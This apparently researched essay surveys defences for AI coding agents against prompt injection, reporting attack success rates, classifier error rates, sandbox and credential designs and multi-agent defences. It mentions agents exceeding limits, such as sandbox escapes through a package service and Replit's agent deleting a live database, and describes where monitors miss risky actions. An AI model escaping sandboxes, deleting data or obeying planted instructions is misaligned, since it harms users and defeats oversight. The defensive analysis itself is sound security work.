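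A filter for visible text has to evaluate the content. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans every file, web page and command output before the agent's model receives it. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe leaves it in place and adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. The agent can therefore still use the text after a false alarm, but the model can also ignore a correct warning.

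In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests of these probes with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The results are for models with extended thinking switched on.

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken without probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
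| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 | 11 |

The probes stopped about 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on three of the models, but made almost no difference on Mythos 5. Every scenario contained an attack, so the test doesn't measure how often the probes flag harmless text. They might do so often in a code repository, where ordinary documentation is full of commands. In the GitHub census, nearly all the texts models labelled as attacks were false alarms. A detector that looks for instructions will also tend to miss attacks that contain none, such as the forged archivist's note or the misleading variable names.

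### Training the model to resist

A developer can also train the model on tasks with planted instructions and reward it for ignoring them. The table's figures without probes mostly reflect this kind of resistance. Opus 5 obeyed the planted instructions in about a twelfth as many attempts as Opus 4.8 did.

Even so, Shade broke 13 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5 at least once. That count is a better guide than the 0.56% rate to the danger from an attacker who can try many texts in private and publish the one that works. The rate is more useful for judging the danger from a stranger who posts only one text.

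Anthropic uses Shade because a model can do well against a fixed list of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. In these tests, Shade applied what it had learned from attacking earlier models to the new ones, without adapting to Opus 5 itself. A real attacker could adapt to Opus 5 by installing Claude Code, but usually wouldn't have Shade's information about the scenarios.

Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition and that worked on several models.

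| Model | Attack succeeds on the first attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20% of the time, compared with about 38% if each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance. The gap suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeating an attack on a hard one adds little chance of success. Attacks on the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time. Anthropic ran the comparison, testing its own models unprotected and the others through public services that may have had extra safeguards.

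Newer models aren't always more resistant to attack. According to *The model regressed. The harness shipped*, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded about 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 6.0% against the older Opus 4.7. Resistance can also vary with the kind of work. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

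These tests count successful attacks but not finished work. In the GitHub replay, Claude Opus 5.5 obeyed no attacks but left half of the issues unanswered, so resisting attacks may lead an agent to finish less work.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is designed to separate instructions from data in agents, as databases do. It uses two models. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, while the reader extracts information from outside text but can't call tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks the sources of each value and checks fixed rules before each tool call.

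Suppose the shop's developer asks such an agent to fix the crash reported in an issue and open a pull request. A stranger has added a line to the issue asking for the cloud-storage key. The planner writes a program that fetches the issue, has the reader identify the faulty function, fetches the file, has the reader write a correction, runs the tests and opens the pull request. Since the planner never sees the issue, the stranger can't add a step to the program. The reader sees the request for the key but can't fetch the key or contact anyone. If the reader names the file that holds the key instead of the one with the faulty function, a rule can keep that file's contents out of the pull request, because the interpreter tracks where they came from.

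The agent might not be able to finish the repair, though. In the original example, a failed test led the agent to the page template, which nobody had mentioned. The planner could write a step in advance for the reader to name the file to change if a test fails, but the reader's answer might depend on the stranger's text. The stranger may then choose which file the agent edits if the rules accept any file name, while rules that reject names that depend on outside text would stop the repair at the failed test.

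Running the tests is also a problem, because it executes a fix written by a model that has read the stranger's text. A strict rule against running anything derived from outside text would forbid these tests. The developer could approve each exception, which brings back permission prompts, or let the tests run in a container that holds no secrets.

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office work such as email, banking and travel, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss would probably be larger in coding, where each step depends more on the result of the last. CaMeL's guarantee covers only which actions the agent takes and where data goes, so the model that reads untrusted data can still return a false summary or a flawed correction.

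Later systems relax the separation. Microsoft's FIDES (2025) can let the planner read outside text, but then treats the planner's history as untrusted and blocks calls with serious consequences. The shop's agent could follow the failed test to the template, but might need approval to publish the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two others, Progent and Conseca, which restrict the tool calls an agent may make. These restrictions limit the damage from a confused deputy but don't establish whose request the agent is carrying out.

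### How well people review commands

Permission prompts appear after the model has chosen an action. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

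Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line program had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover Python or another interpreter, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers didn't know the study was about approvals. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, but approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 prompts.

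The testers worked in a test environment and had none of their own code at risk, so developers may be more careful on real projects. The fall during a session is stronger evidence, because the setting stayed the same. This fall is consistent with Goel's account of approval fatigue.

### What auto mode checks

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit files inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Hostile text in a file therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve a bad action.

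When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to answer.

Anthropic has measured the classifier's errors on several sets of actions, including attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers tested the classifier on tasks where the user's goal was clear but its scope wasn't. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the figures from that study.

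| Test | Auto mode's errors |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Allowed 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | Allowed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Allowed 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | Allowed 7% |
| Risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks (the outside study) | Allowed 81% |

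The 17% and 81% figures are compatible. The outside researchers chose ambiguous tasks, which are the hardest for the classifier, so their 81% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The outside study also found that agents made many risky changes by editing project files. Anthropic exempts these edits from the classifier's checks because developers can review them in version control. But a project file can control a server or a build, so an edit may take effect before anyone reviews it.

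Auto mode probably doesn't reduce completed work much, since a wrong block usually means one more attempt. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests, but those users may differ from the rest in other ways.

It also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people may keep manual approval for riskier work, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

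Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommended using it in isolated environments.

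### Running a command before approving it

An approver that reads only a command's text can't tell what a script run by that command will do. For instance, `make clean` deletes whatever the project's build file lists for deletion, which may be temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Zhu and colleagues exploited this limitation by hiding scripts in test files.

Wu and colleagues built Caper to judge commands by their effects. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in the container without network access and records the files it changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

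The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 8 of the tasks with Caper and in at least 36 with each of six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its result may differ from the product's. Caper blocked only one of 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The approvers that relied on text blocked dangerous and harmless versions alike. On 682 broader tasks, the harm rate was 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the others.

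Each system attempted each task only once, but the gap on the hidden-tool tasks is too large to be chance. Caper can't undo effects outside the container, so it has to block ordinary network traffic while it tests a command. A planted line of code that does nothing until it reaches continuous integration would appear in the report only as a changed file, and the approving model would have to detect the danger.

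### Sandboxes, credentials and network limits

If every earlier defence fails, the harm still depends on what the agent can reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code has an optional sandbox that isolates shell commands from the network and the rest of the file system. Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. A limit like this would also have stopped GhostApproval if it applied to a link's real target.

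Terok, an open-source environment by Vyskočil and colleagues, is designed for agents that may be hostile. The agent can work inside a container without asking for approval, and three more safeguards control the container's connections to everything outside it.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What the agent can still reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container | The developer's other files and programs | Everything inside the container, including the project's code |
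| Outbound firewall | Data that could go to unapproved sites | Approved sites |
| Git gateway | The project's real repository | A local copy, from which a person forwards changes |
| Credential vault | The text of keys and passwords | The services those keys open, through a proxy |

The vault hides a key from the agent that uses it. The agent sends its request without the key, and a proxy outside the container adds the key before forwarding the request to the service. Hostile text can't make the agent reveal a key it never receives, but it could still make the agent use the service and run up a bill.

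The firewall has a similar gap. If GitHub is on the approved list, an attacker may be able to receive the project's code through GitHub, just as the Comment and Control attacks used it to steal secrets. The vault would keep secrets out of the agent's reach, but the agent needs the source code to do its work. In OpenAI's tests, agents escaped through the one package service that their sandboxes could reach.

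Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen token. The outsider who published the altered Cline package used a token eight days after Cline had tried to revoke it, and a token that expired within an hour would no longer have worked. Short expiry times wouldn't stop an attack that uses the token immediately, such as code planted in a release workflow.

Terok's git gateway lets a developer review the finished work instead of every command. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this review is still a burden, especially if the agent hides what it has done. If the developer overlooks a malicious line, it will run later in continuous integration. In July 2026, researchers showed that a sandbox can fail when programs outside it trust the agent's output.

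Terok's developers don't report any attack tests, so the argument for it relies on its design. They also assume that the agent can't break out of the container and that the model provider is honest. The main drawback is the work of setting limits. Terok notifies the user when an agent tries to reach a new site, and a user who approves every site without thinking gradually removes the firewall's protection. Anthropic similarly describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

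### Limits and records for sub-agents

In a group of agents, a check on one agent may not have access to the user's request to another. A sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instructions in place of the user's request, so any task it is given appears authorised. Claude Code therefore uses a classifier to check a task before the orchestrator delegates it, and can block it. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If something looks wrong, the orchestrator still receives the sub-agent's report, but with a warning.

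Another rule in Claude Code makes it harder to give a sub-agent narrower permissions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code ignores a sub-agent's own permission mode when the main agent is in auto mode. A developer who wanted one sub-agent to ask before every edit would have to limit it another way, for instance by removing its editing tools.

Records of where information came from could help an orchestrator recognise an instruction from a third party in a sub-agent's report. CaMeL keeps such a record for every value. Caper keeps a rougher one, listing the files that a process read before it produced output or tried to send something. The list gives the approver a reason to check whether the output contains anything from those files, but doesn't prove that it does.

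Auto mode's classifier doesn't see tool results, so it can't distinguish a job name the agent found in a database from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text away from the classifier. A record of only each value's source, without its text, could avoid much of this trade-off.

### INFA-Guard and agents that pass on an attack

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that looks for signs of an attack in the messages between agents. The paper distinguishes attackers from infected agents, which start with a correct answer and change it under an attacker's influence. Infected agents can keep spreading the error after the attacker is removed.

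A small neural network estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker or infected, based on its messages and how they change between rounds. An agent can be infected only through a neighbour, so the training penalises implausible guesses. For agent $i$, the penalty is

$$p_i\,(1-a_i)^2\,(1-b_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the agent is infected, $a_i$ is the highest estimate that one of its neighbours is an attacker, and $b_i$ is the highest estimate that one of them is infected. The penalty is large when an agent looks infected but all its neighbours look harmless. INFA-Guard then replaces suspected attackers with copies of a trustworthy agent and has a language model correct the replies of infected ones.

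The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful responses after three rounds of messages.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, no defence | Qwen3-235B, INFA-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading arguments about common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 13.4% |
| Misleading arguments about mathematics problems | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
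| Hostile tools | 67.5% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| False entries in memory | 38.3% | 6.1% | 44.0% | 8.7% |

INFA-Guard added less than 10% to the number of tokens used. Zhou and colleagues claim that it had the lowest attack rate in every test, but their own results show that a rival system, AgentSafe, did better with Qwen3-235B and hostile tools, reducing the rate to 0.3%.

None of the tasks involved coding, and most depended on a majority of agents reaching the right answer. In a coding group, one agent with a shell can do serious harm even if all the others resist. INFA-Guard also has to observe at least one round of messages before it can act, which may be too late to stop a theft. It would probably miss an instruction that spreads through project files rather than messages, like Fu and colleagues' self-copying tests.

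### Better models or limits outside them?

Anthropic expects auto mode to become safer as models' judgement improves, and argues that an imperfect classifier can still be valuable. The Decoder made a stronger claim in a July headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that no current training method can guarantee obedience, and that if an attacker can trick one model, a second model watching it may fall for the same trick. Jha and colleagues find that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement, and they list enforceable limits on agents' authority as an open research problem.

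The strongest evidence for better models as a defence comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs tried each of 72 attacks ten times on several models in Claude Code and Codex. In some tasks the tools returned text, and in others the agent had to operate a browser through screenshots.

| Agent | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Recent Claude models with all checks off | 0.09% on average |
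| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted the attacks better without any checks than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to stop. Codex's reviewer still stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so an extra check helps more when the model itself is less resistant to attack. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which, if anything, could have put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage. OpenAI has since changed Codex's reviewer.

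The result behind The Decoder's headline depended on auto mode. With it on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Without it, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, across 11 scenarios, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5 resisted nearly all the coding attacks, but browser attacks on it succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, so its training had evidently not made it equally resistant in both settings. Auto mode stopped all of those browser attacks, but it is itself a set of models, and the AI Now researchers got a malicious program past it.

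A fixed limit on what an agent can do doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. If the cloud-storage key isn't in the container, an agent that obeys every hostile instruction still can't send it out. Fixed limits also protect against harm that involves no attacker, such as when Replit's agent deleted a live database. But this protection depends on the software that enforces the limit. OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, failed because of flaws in a package service.

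Many rules also can't be enforced this way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automatic classifier estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human checks suggested the true share is lower. A permission rule can block a command or access to a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't inspect what a commit contains.

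For the remaining rules, developers depend on the model or on some other check. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code didn't cross any of four boundaries in 15 runs per boundary. It didn't try to get around a refused connection, use a login token it had found, obey a planted instruction or add a planted package. But the counts combine runs under different conditions, so they don't show how much the written rules contributed. Fifteen runs per boundary are also too few to rule out an occasional crossing.
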